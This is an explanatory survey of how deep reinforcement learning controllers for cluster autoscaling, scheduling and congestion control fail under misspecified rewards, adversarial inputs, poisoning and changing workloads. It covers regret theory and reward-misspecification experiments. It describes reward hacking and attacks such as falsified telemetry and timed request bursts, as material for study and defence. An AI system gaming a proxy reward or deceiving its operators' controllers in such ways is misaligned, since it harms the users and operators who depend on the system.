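# How deep reinforcement learning controllers for resource allocation fail in hostile and changing environments

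## What these controllers do and how they can fail

A resource allocation controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and decides how to divide a scarce resource, such as servers among computing jobs, link capacity among senders on a network, spectrum among radios, or green time among the approaches to a junction. Most controllers in use follow rules that engineers write and tune by hand. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed replacing those rules with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns its decision rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The published results are often good, but operators, at least in cloud computing, have mostly kept their hand-tuned rules. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) set out to test the usual explanation, that learned controllers perform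 worse when measurements arrive late or noisy, demand shifts, or other users interfere.

### An autoscaler, step by step

An autoscaler is a controller that chooses how many identical copies, or replicas, of a web service to run. It should run enough replicas to keep requests from queuing and users from waiting, without making the operator pay for idle machines.

The best-known autoscaler belongs to Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run services on clusters of machines. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, a page of the official documentation, gives the core of the rule in one line:

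desired replicas = ⌈current replicas × current metric ÷ target metric⌉

A simple autoscaling rule multiplies the number of replicas by the ratio of current to target CPU utilisation, so four replicas running at 75% against a target of 50% become six. If the ratio is within 10% of 1, the number of replicas stays the same. The full specification, as Khilji and colleagues implement it, adds a five-minute window that stops a single low reading from removing replicas at once. The rule involves no forecasting or learning, and it serves as the *baseline controller* in a comparison with a learned controller.

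Rossi (2021), in *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment*, poses the same task as a reinforcement learning problem small enough to lay out in full. The *state* is the information the controller acts on, here a pair (k, u), where k is the number of replicas, from 1 to 10, and u is CPU utilisation in steps of a tenth. The *action* is to remove a replica, do nothing, or add one. The *transition* is the move to the next state, and it is partly random; P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. Adding a replica at 80% utilisation will probably lower the next reading, but not if requests double in the same minute. These requests are the controller's *workload*, the outside demand that it has to serve and does not choose.

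The *reward* is a number that reaches the controller after each step. Rossi works with a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed:

c = w_perf · c_perf + w_res · c_res

The first term is a penalty that applies whenever average response time exceeds 15 milliseconds, the second grows with the number of replicas, and the two weights sum to 1. Training optimizes the total over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the *discount factor* γ shrinks later amounts. Rossi sets γ to 0.99, so a penalty a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its original size. With γ at 0.5, a penalty only ten steps away would count for about 0.1%, and the controller would have almost no incentive to add replicas before a surge in demand. Training produces a *policy*, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

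Rossi's simpler version, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run cost of each action in each state. Ten replica counts and eleven utilisation levels make a table of about 300 entries. After every step the controller revises one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [c + γ min Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket holds a new estimate, which is the cost just incurred plus the discounted value of the lowest entry for the new state. With α at 0.1, the current entry moves a tenth of the way towards this estimate. For example, if the current entry is 5.0, the cost is 0.4 and the lowest entry for the new state is 4.0, the new estimate is 4.36 and the entry becomes 4.94. The controller usually takes the action with the lowest entry, but about one time in ten it tries another, because it cannot learn the cost of actions it never takes. This is called *exploration*, and on a live system it means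 deliberately accepting some bad decisions.

The method becomes *deep* when a neural network with several layers replaces the table. Rossi's network has two hidden layers of 15 neurons and about as many adjustable numbers as the table has entries, so it saves no memory at this size. But it does generalise, so experience at 70% utilisation also changes its estimates at 80%. For larger problems, a table is not an option. In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) faced up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of state and action, and justified the approximation by arguing that nearby states call for similar actions. However, a network also returns an answer for states unlike any in its training, without any indication that the answer is a guess.

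Training methods differ in the experience they can use. An *on-policy* method learns from decisions its current policy has just made, then discards the records. An *off-policy* method keeps records in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, including those from earlier policies. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) explains why the choice matters once conditions change. On-policy methods need a lot of interaction with the live system and forget easily because they discard old experience. Off-policy methods need less data but train less stably, and their results depend heavily on which old records the buffer keeps.

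### Systems that recur in the research

DeepRM (Mao and colleagues, 2016) packs jobs with known CPU and memory needs into a cluster, aiming to keep the average slowdown low, where slowdown is a job's completion time divided by its ideal duration. Its baselines are shortest job first; a packing rule that favours the job whose needs best match the free resources; and Tetris*, which combines the two. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, which schedules jobs made of dependent stages by choosing which stage runs next and how many workers each job gets. Its simple baselines are first come first served, equal sharing and shortest job first.

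The Rossi autoscaler (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019, *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning*) changes both the number of containers and their size. Its reinforcement learning is not deep, because it stores its estimates in a table rather than a neural network. Evidence about it is therefore relevant to learned control in general but does not test the weaknesses specific to neural networks.

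The other systems manage network capacity. Pensieve (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017, *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*) picks the bitrate of each few-second chunk of a streamed video. Simple players base this choice on recent download speed or on how much video is in the buffer. A stronger baseline, model predictive control, forecasts throughput and solves for the best bitrates over the next few chunks. Aurora (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*) sets the rate at which a computer sends data over a shared link. Its usual baseline is TCP CUBIC, the Linux default, which cuts its rate after packet loss, whatever the cause. Orca, a later congestion controller, uses a conventional TCP algorithm for moment-to-moment decisions and a neural network to adjust that algorithm at longer intervals.

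DeepRM, Decima, Pensieve and Aurora learn in simulation and can then run *frozen*, with their parameters fixed, while the Rossi autoscaler keeps learning as it runs. After deployment, a frozen controller has no learning signal to corrupt, but its policy cannot improve when the environment changes. A controller that keeps learning can adapt, but it has to explore on real users. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore pair the learner with a monitor and a *fallback policy*, a trusted simple controller that takes over when performance leaves a safe range. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey an intermediate design, in which the parameters stay fixed but the input includes a history of recent experience, so that behaviour can change without retraining. These controllers have to identify which parts of the history still apply. The distinction between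 frozen and learning controllers is easy to overlook in published comparisons, but Khilji and colleagues found that it could reverse a comparison's conclusion.

### Wrong rewards, adversaries and change

The *true reward* measures what the operator wants. The controller trains on a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, and any gap between the two is *reward misspecification*. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Some gaps are obvious, as when Rossi's deep controller left its service overloaded because its reward put all the weight on saving resources. Others are harder to see because of how performance is measured. If one request in a thousand waits five seconds, it adds only five milliseconds to the average response time, so a penalty on that average barely changes.

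The weights in a reward function also cause trouble. Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second and latency in seconds, so an extra second of latency lowers the reward as much as losing 100 packets per second of throughput. Jay and colleagues chose the scale to balance the terms on their training links, but on a link many times faster, the throughput term would grow relative to the others. Khilji and colleagues object to including a *service-level objective*, such as a latency limit, in the sum at all. The system must meet such an objective, and they call it a category error to make it a term that the controller may trade away.

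Adversaries can attack a controller at several points. An *observation attack* alters the controller's inputs at run time. For example, an autoscaler reads 40% utilisation when the true figure is 80%, and removes a replica from a service that needs more. Researchers usually limit how much the attacker can change. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing such disturbances, searches within a distance ε of the true input for an input that changes the network's output. This search requires a network that the library can differentiate.

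*Poisoning* targets the learning process instead. An attacker who falsifies the response times used to compute the reward can teach an autoscaler to run too few replicas, and the autoscaler will keep doing so after the tampering stops, until further training corrects it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on table-based learners in which the number of steps needed to teach a harmful policy grew only polynomially with the number of states.

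An attacker can also change the environment without falsifying any measurements, for instance by sending requests in bursts timed to the autoscaler's decisions. Doing this during training is also poisoning. An *adversarial trace* is a sequence of conditions generated to make a given controller perform badly at run time.

The remaining way to attack the controller is by using the same resource. A rival sender on the same link can push the controller into bad states through its choice of sending pattern, without tampering with anything. Aurora is exposed to this because its next state depends partly on senders whose number and algorithms it cannot observe. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many attacks assume privileged access to the environment, the model or its communication channels, which an attack through ordinary participation can do without. Wu, Wang and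 colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also list attacks on the controller's actions and on the policy itself, but those generally require some access inside the controller.

An environment can change even without an attacker. It is *non-stationary* when its dynamics or rewards change over time, and how a controller must respond depends on how they change. Under gradual drift, as when a service gains users over months, old experience loses value slowly, and the controller can give it less weight. After an abrupt shift, such as a product launch, old experience may be misleading immediately, so the controller has to detect the shift quickly. When conditions recur, as with weekdays and weekends, the controller should retain old experience because it will become useful again. But neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of learned behaviour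 for old conditions when a network trains on new ones. Hamadanian and colleagues plotted request rates from a production cluster and found that they changed sometimes smoothly, sometimes abruptly, and sometimes with no discernible pattern, so a design that handles only one type of change will not be enough.

Other learners can also change a controller's environment. If two autoscalers share machines and both keep learning, each faces shifting dynamics even though the hardware and users stay the same. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about multi-agent systems generally.

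*Distribution shift*, a related but separate idea, is a difference between the conditions a controller is trained in and those it is used in. A frozen controller trained in an inaccurate simulator is subject to it from the first day of use, even if the live system never changes.

### Operating conditions that resemble attacks

Suppose measurements reach the autoscaler ten seconds late. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) writes a delay of τ steps as oₜ = sₜ₋τ, meaning the policy treats an old state as the current one. If utilisation climbs from 50% to 80% within those ten seconds, the input is wrong by 30 percentage points, and the network produces the same output whether a slow monitoring pipeline or an intruder caused the error. An attacker might well choose to delay measurements because the error is largest when load is changing fastest, which is when the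 decision matters most.

Khilji and colleagues extend the comparison to other everyday conditions. The table's first two columns follow their scheme, and the third shows what a real attacker would add.

| Ordinary condition | Attack it resembles | What an attacker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late or noisy telemetry | Observation attack | Errors aimed where the policy is most sensitive |
| Service-level objective used as a proxy reward | Reward poisoning | A gap that serves the attacker's goal |
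| Other tenants on the same machines | Hostile co-users | Behaviour optimised against the controller |
| Abrupt workload shift | Environment poisoning | Choice of the new conditions and their timing |

Attacks least resemble interference from other tenants, as Khilji and colleagues concede, because independent workloads compete for resources without targeting anyone. An attack with a budget of ε tests the worst errors up to that size, whereas natural errors are rarely the worst possible but may be much larger than ε. A controller's performance under attack is therefore an uncertain guide to its performance under bad telemetry. The baseline controller also relies on the same late measurements, so harm to the learned controller does not by itself show that the baseline would have done better. For example, a threshold rule acting on stale utilisation can add replicas, add more because the measurements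 do not yet show the effect, and then overshoot in the other direction.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can prove limits that engineering cannot remove, or guarantee that losses stay below a bound, but the assumptions behind these results, such as a finite set of states or a cap on how much the environment changes, often fail for a neural network in a live cluster. Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards isolate a cause because the researcher changes only the proxy reward. They provide little evidence of how often engineers make the same error. Simulated attacks show that a weakness exists for an attacker with a stated level of access, but they do not establish whether anyone has that access.

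Automatic search yields concrete failures that others can replay, but finding none proves little. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but only for a stated property and range of inputs. Tests under changing workloads measure adaptation only to the changes tested. Field trials include what simulators omit, but conditions vary from day to day, so small differences take a lot of data to detect, and a trial without an attacker doesn't show how the controller responds to attacks.

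Operators want to know whether a learned controller beats the one they already run, and re-evaluations against those existing controllers address that question. Many of these re-evaluations still take place in simulators. Khilji and colleagues point out that the public simulators they used model queues and arrivals but leave out contention between programs, very short bursts and scheduling jitter. They argue that comparing two controllers on the same simulated workload remains valid despite these omissions. That holds for the ranking inside the simulator, but the ranking could change on a real cluster if the missing effects hurt one controller more than the other.

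## What theory says about learning in hostile and changing environments

Theorists usually model a changing environment as a game against an adversary who picks the changes, since a guarantee against the worst sequence of changes also covers every milder one. They score the learner by its *regret*, the reward it loses over time compared with a stated reference policy. Some results are guarantees and others are proofs of impossibility, depending largely on whether the adversary controls only the rewards or also how the system responds to actions.

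### Static and dynamic regret

Let fₜ(π) be the expected reward of policy π under the conditions of round t, and πₜ the policy that the controller uses in that round. Over T rounds,

static regret = max_π Σ fₜ(π) − Σ fₜ(πₜ)

dynamic regret = Σ max_π fₜ(π) − Σ fₜ(πₜ)

Static regret compares the controller with the best single policy in hindsight, and dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes that, for an allocator dividing up a resource, dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret.

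Suppose a service needs six replicas by day and two by night, and a controller receives a reward of 1 for each hour with the right number. The best fixed number earns 12 a day and a perfect schedule earns 24. A controller that earns 15 has a static regret of −3 and a dynamic regret of 9, so it does better than the best fixed number but well short of the perfect schedule. In most of the results below, the fixed reference is a policy, which may react to utilisation and is therefore harder to beat than a fixed number.

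Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √T is 1,000 after a million rounds, which averages 0.1% of the maximum reward per round when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If regret is linear, the average loss per round does not shrink to zero. Static regret has some practical value for operators. If their hand-written rule is one of the reference policies, a learner with sublinear static regret will do about as well as the rule or better in the long run.

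### When only the rewards change

An autoscaler may face machine prices that change every hour while the effect of adding a replica stays the same. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour proved in 2009 that a learner can achieve static regret of order √T in such problems. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) restates their conditions: there are finitely many states and actions, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and an adversary sets the loss of every state and action in each round. The system must also *mix*, meaning the influence of its starting state fades at a steady rate under any policy.

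The proof places a small learner in every state. Each learner keeps weights on the available actions and shifts weight towards those that have done well, counting later consequences as well as immediate reward. Because the dynamics are fixed, any reference policy spends a fixed share of its time in each state, so the total regret against it is the sum of the learners' local regrets, weighted by those shares. Each local regret grows as √T, so the total does too. The proof must also account for the controller changing its policy as it learns. Because the process mixes, a controller that changes its policy slowly visits each state about as often as it would have if it had always followed its current policy.

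Later work relaxed these conditions. In *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019), the adversary may choose each reward function after seeing the history so far. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites bounds that hold even when the learner starts without knowing the transitions, as long as the transitions stay fixed.

### When the dynamics change too

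The argument fails if the adversary can alter the transitions. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) explain in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that changing a single step can make the same policy reach a given state often in one episode and rarely in the next. The share of time the policy spends in each state is then no longer constant, so good decisions in individual states no longer guarantee a good overall result.

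Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, showed that the learner can still succeed if every transition rule the adversary may use mixes. Their algorithm keeps a weight on each reference policy and switches rarely. Its expected regret is at most

(4 + 2τ²) √(T log |Π|) + log |Π|

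where |Π| is the number of reference policies and τ measures how slowly the system mixes. Rossi's small autoscaler has 110 states and three actions, which gives about 3 × 10⁵² deterministic policies. The logarithm of that number is only 121, so the regret bound is moderate, but no computer can update 10⁵² weights. The learner must also see the complete transition rule and loss function after each round, whereas an autoscaler only sees the result of what it did. And the adversary must fix its sequence in advance, which is a fair description of an ordinary workload but not of an attacker who watches the controller.

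Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gave strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists without mixing. They studied a learner that picks a path through a new graph in every round, and showed that any efficient algorithm with sublinear regret for this task could also solve *learning parity with noise* efficiently. In that problem, a learner sees strings of bits with labels that are sometimes wrong. The correct label depends on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, and the learner has to work out which bits those are. Nobody knows an efficient method, and cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that there isn't one.

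The construction turns a string of bits into a graph with two parallel rails, a and b. Where a bit is 1, the path may stay on its rail or cross to the other; where it is 0, the path must stay. The final edge has a loss of y from rail a and 1 − y from rail b, where y is the label, 0 or 1. Suppose a policy starts on rail a and crosses only at a chosen set of positions, whenever the bit there is 1. It ends on rail b if those positions hold an odd number of 1s and on rail a otherwise, so its loss is 1 exactly when the parity disagrees with the label. A path-finding algorithm that nearly matched the best policy of this type would therefore predict labels nearly as well as the best parity rule.

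This result is conditional and requires an adversary who controls both the graphs and the costs. Efficient algorithms exist when either is random. For an adversary with few graphs to choose from, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient method whose regret grows as the number of distinct graphs times √T, whereas the hardness proof uses a number of graphs that grows in proportion to T. A network that switches among a handful of configurations is therefore manageable.

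### Opponents whose actions change the dynamics

Rivals on a shared link or radio band also change the dynamics, often through actions that the controller cannot see. Tian and colleagues model this as a *Markov game*, in which the next state and the reward depend on both players' actions. An episode has H steps and the players meet for K episodes. They proved that some games with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent force every algorithm to a worst-case static regret of order

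min{ √(2ᴴ K), K }

so regret is linear until the number of episodes reaches about 2ᴴ.

The proof uses a combination lock. The learner has to enter H secret bits and receives a reward only at the end, if all of them are right. In every episode the opponent scrambles the intermediate states with fresh random bits, so they carry no information about which entries were correct. The learner can only try the 2ᴴ combinations one at a time. A controller that acts once a minute in hour-long episodes has H = 60, and 2⁶⁰ episodes would last more than 100 trillion years. Faster computers would not help, because the learner lacks information.

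*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows that regret can be linear up to about 2ᴴ episodes even when the opponent follows a single fixed rule and the learner sees all of its actions. The result requires a rule that depends on the history of play. TCP CUBIC has such a rule, since its sending rate depends on earlier losses. The theorem concerns specially designed opponents, so it does not show that CUBIC is hard to learn against, but it does rule out a general guarantee for controllers that share a link with rule-based senders.

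Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, determined the optimal regret rate when an adversary chooses new transitions in each episode. With S states, A actions and K episodes of length H, the rate is √((SA)ᴴ K), which is sublinear in the number of episodes but exponential in their length. They also showed that the best policy must take the history into account, so the usual practice of acting on the current state alone is suboptimal.

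There are two known ways to avoid the exponential regret, and both make the problem easier. In one, Schlisselberg and colleagues assume that the adversary controls only certain steps of each episode, such as the passage through one vulnerable router. Regret is then exponential only in the number of those steps. With the state and action counts of Rossi's autoscaler, each additional vulnerable step multiplies the regret bound by about 18 if the steps are consecutive, or about 190 if they are scattered. If the learner does not know which steps are vulnerable, regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K.

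The other way is to measure regret against a weaker benchmark. Tian and colleagues replaced the best policy in hindsight with the *minimax value*, the reward that the learner could secure against a perfect opponent, and obtained regret of order K^(2/3). However, a controller can meet this benchmark while performing far below what a mild opponent would have allowed. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, the reward that the learner could secure against the moves the opponent actually made, and obtains regret of order √K.

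They also explain why an earlier algorithm could not do better than K^(2/3). Suppose a state has a cost of 0 for 990,000 rounds and then a cost of 1 in each of the next 10,000. A running average of its cost never rises above 0.01, so over those last 10,000 rounds the learner's earlier decisions are based on a total estimated cost of under 100, when the real total is 10,000. Forgetting faster reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues avoids the trade-off by tracking a list of candidate predictions for all states at once, but the list can hold (HK + 1)ˢ entries, which is too many to run the algorithm on problems of a useful size.

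### Limiting how much the environment changes

Most environments are not out to defeat the controller, and a *variation budget* is a way of stating this as an assumption: the environment may change arbitrarily, but only by a limited total amount. With such a limit, guarantees on dynamic regret become possible. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define one budget for rewards and one for transitions. For rewards it is

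B_r = Σₜ max over s, a of |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

and the transition budget adds up changes in the transition probabilities in the same manner. Their algorithm has dynamic regret of order (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) T^(3/4), multiplied by terms for the size of the problem.

The algorithm learns from a sliding window of recent data, but a window alone is not enough. Transitions recorded at different times can combine into a model in which some state looks almost unreachable, even though it was easy to reach at every moment. The estimated travel time between states can then grow as long as the window. Cheung and colleagues fixed this by widening the algorithm's set of plausible models.

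Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, improved the rate to

min{ √(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T }

where Δ is the total change, measured by how much the expected reward of any policy can move from one round to the next, and L is one more than the number of changes. In most settings this is the best rate possible, and the algorithm does not need to know L or Δ. For systems that run without episodes, as an autoscaler does, the full result requires some advance knowledge, such as the longest travel time between states.

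A simple calculation explains the exponents. A learner that starts afresh every W steps loses about √W in reward to learning in each window, or T/√W in total, and about ΔW in total to change within the windows. The two losses are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), which gives a total of order Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the learner should restart every 10,000 steps if the budget is 1 and every 100 if it is 1,000. The table gives the resulting average loss per step as a share of the maximum reward, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

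| Total change over a million steps | Rate of Cheung and colleagues | Rate of Wei and Luo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Abrupt changes cause less loss if they are rare. With a single shift, L is 2 and the √(LT) term gives an average loss of about 0.14%. Daily cycles cause a much larger loss. If the reward of some policy rises by 0.5 and falls back each day, and the controller acts every minute, the changes add up to a budget of about 694 over a million steps, which gives a loss of roughly 9%. Each day's rise and fall adds to the budget even if it is identical to the previous day's, unless the time of day is part of the state.

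These percentages describe scaling and are not guarantees. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) put the constants and logarithms back into Wei and Luo's bound and found that it exceeds the worst possible loss until T passes 4 × 10¹⁴. The algorithm detects change by running copies of a learner over different time spans and restarting when their results differ from what is expected. They proved that these tests cannot trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or about 2,400 years of decisions made once a minute. In shorter runs, the algorithm in effect restarts at random. In their simulations of a simpler, single-state problem, methods built on standard statistical change detection did consistently better.

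They also point out that under steady drift, where the change per step does not shrink to zero, Δ grows in proportion to T and even the best possible regret is linear in T. For example, a service whose conditions shift by 0.001 per step stays in the table's middle row for as long as it runs.

### Planning for the worst case

A *robust Markov decision process* takes a different approach. The designer specifies in advance a set of transition probabilities that might be true, and computes the policy with the best worst-case result. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, laid out the theory in 2005. The value of a state satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of its successors:

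V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ P(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here P(s, a) is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of transition probabilities considered possible after action a in state s. The controller assumes the worst member of the set for each action, then picks the best action.

The equation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that nature may choose separately for every state and action, and no choice restricts another. This lets a computer solve the problem one state at a time, but it is often unrealistic. If the unknown is a product's future popularity, for example, that one fact governs demand in every state. A rectangular set still allows demand to be high whenever the controller runs few replicas and low whenever it runs many. Customers don't behave that way, though an attacker who times bursts to the autoscaler's decisions might.

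Large sets therefore lead to over-cautious policies. Suppose a spare replica costs 1 a minute and a surge without a spare costs 10. If the probability of a surge is 5% a minute, running without the spare costs 0.5 a minute on average and is the better choice. If the designer allows for any probability up to 20% to be safe, the worst-case average cost without the spare is 2 a minute, so the robust policy always keeps the spare. While the true probability is 5%, that policy costs twice as much as necessary.

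A controller that uses past events as well as the current state can recover some of this loss. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) considers an adversary that must stick to one choice. The controller can learn that choice by ordinary reinforcement learning, provided the adversary cannot trap it in one part of the system. In some cases, it can also earn more reward than any policy based on the current state alone.

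### When only the observation is false

Robust decision processes let the world itself be worse than expected, whereas an observation attack leaves the world unchanged. Zhang and colleagues introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* for this case in 2020. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, restate it as follows. In true state s, the attacker shows the controller some state s̃ from an allowed set B(s) of nearby states. The controller acts on s̃, but the reward and the next state depend on s. For a given policy π, the value under the strongest attack is

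V(s) = min_{s̃ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | s̃) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

For example, if true utilisation is 80%, the attacker might be able to report anything from 70% to 90%, and would choose the reading that leads the controller to the action with the worst long-term effect. When the controller's policy is fixed, choosing false readings is an ordinary decision problem, so the attacker can use reinforcement learning too.

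In an ordinary decision process, one policy is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed that under attack there may be no such policy. Suppose the attacker can make 45% and 55% utilisation look the same, and the controller should remove a replica at 45% but add one at 55%. A policy that treats the ambiguous reading as 45% is best if the system starts there but bad if it starts at 55%, and the reverse is true of a policy that treats it as 55%. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that remembering past observations does not solve this problem, which makes sense because there is nothing to remember at the first step. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this result as a sign that robustness and good performance may conflict.

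An optimal robust policy exists if the distribution of starting conditions is known. Memory helps because it lets a controller detect patterns in a sequence of false readings. Kaplowitz and colleagues gave the first algorithm for approximating such policies. Their larger tests include the Atari game Freeway with a horizon of 12 steps, a much simpler problem than cluster scheduling.

### The competitive ratio

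Regret compares a controller with a reference policy. The *competitive ratio*, which is more common in the theory of online allocation, compares it with an optimum computed with full knowledge of the future:

competitive ratio = max over all input sequences of (offline optimum ÷ value the algorithm obtains)

A competitive ratio of 2 means that the algorithm always gets at least half of what was possible. Suppose a provider sells a fixed stock of machine time to customers who arrive one by one. Selling to everyone leaves nothing for a late customer who would have paid far more, but holding out for that customer may leave the stock unsold. If every offer lies between v_min and v_max per unit and each request is tiny compared with the stock, a known threshold rule achieves a ratio of ln(v_max/v_min) + 1. When the best customers pay 100 times as much as the worst, the ratio is about 5.6. The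 guarantee requires no forecast, but the provider must know the range of offers.

Du, Huang and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, tried to learn such an algorithm. One neural network posts a price to each arriving user, and another generates the users' budgets to make the first do badly. They avoided reinforcement learning because they considered it prone to getting stuck in poor solutions, and derived updates for every possible price instead of only the prices tried. In one test the allocator had five units to sell to up to 25 users, with budgets rising from 1 to 5, and the sequence could stop at any point. The smallest achievable worst-case gap between the offline optimum and the allocator's result was 7.834. Against an adversary that followed a standard reweighting rule, the allocator's average gap settled near 8 after 40,000 training sequences.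 In a smaller test with both networks learning, the gap also came close to its theoretical value.

The networks were trained on the gap, not the competitive ratio. In the 25-user test, both the exact solution that Du and colleagues computed and the trained network always reject the first five users. If demand stops there, the allocator earns nothing and the offline optimum is 5. That gap counts as acceptable, but the competitive ratio is infinite. Du and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee. Their convergence proof requires the adversary to reach its best strategy in every round, but in practice they gave it one approximate update.

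### Assumptions that deep controllers break

Most of these guarantees assume finitely many states and actions, as does recent work such as *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They are little help when there are too many of them, because regret of order √(SAT), a typical rate for a fixed environment, only falls below T once the number of steps, T, exceeds the number of state-action combinations. DeepRM has up to 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) instead assumes that the dynamics belong to a known family of smooth, well-behaved functions and drift within a variation budget. These assumptions may suit a physical machine better than a queue that overflows abruptly at capacity.

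Robust methods require someone to choose an uncertainty set. If the true conditions fall outside it, the worst-case value no longer bounds the policy's performance, but a set that is larger than necessary makes the policy wasteful. The equations also require exact maxima and minima, which gradient descent may not find when training a deep controller. If a search for attacks stops too early, it will overestimate how robust the policy is. In every case, the theory takes the reward as given, so a bound on lost proxy reward does not limit the loss of true reward when the two differ.

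Restarting theory also fits deep reinforcement learning controllers poorly. The proofs assume that the designer schedules restarts to help the learner adapt by forgetting old experience, but catastrophic forgetting is unplanned. Regret bounds for learners also do not cover frozen controllers, which stop learning once deployed. One lasting shift in the workload can leave such a controller with dynamic regret that grows linearly over time.

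The impossibility results, by contrast, do not depend on how the controller works. The combination-lock argument holds for any algorithm, including a neural network of any size and the Kubernetes scaling rule, so it gives an operator no reason to prefer one over the other.

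## Experiments with wrongly specified rewards

Regret theory takes the reward as given, but operators usually adopt a proxy because the true reward is hard to measure, so they can rarely check directly whether the proxy is sound. In a simulator, researchers can define both rewards, train a controller on the proxy and score it on the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this for nine proxies in four tasks in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe the paper by Pan and colleagues as the first peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking. Several later studies of how to prevent reward hacking have reused that paper's tasks.

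### Nine proxies in four tasks

The traffic task is the closest of the four to resource allocation, because cars compete for road space. A neural network sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one. It observes only its own cars and their immediate neighbours. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. In the pandemic task, the controller raises, lowers or keeps the level of social restrictions each day, using test results because it does not observe the true number of infections. In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose for a simulated diabetic patient every five minutes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river.

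The proxies contain three types of error. A proxy with the wrong *weights* includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. One with the wrong *concept* measures a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. One with the wrong *scope* covers too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

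| Task | Error in the proxy | Type | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Weights | No harmful drop |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Weights | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Fell abruptly |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty on illness | Weights | No harmful drop |
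| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No harmful drop |
| Riverraid | Penalty on shooting added | Concept | No harmful drop |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Concept | Fell, but not abruptly |

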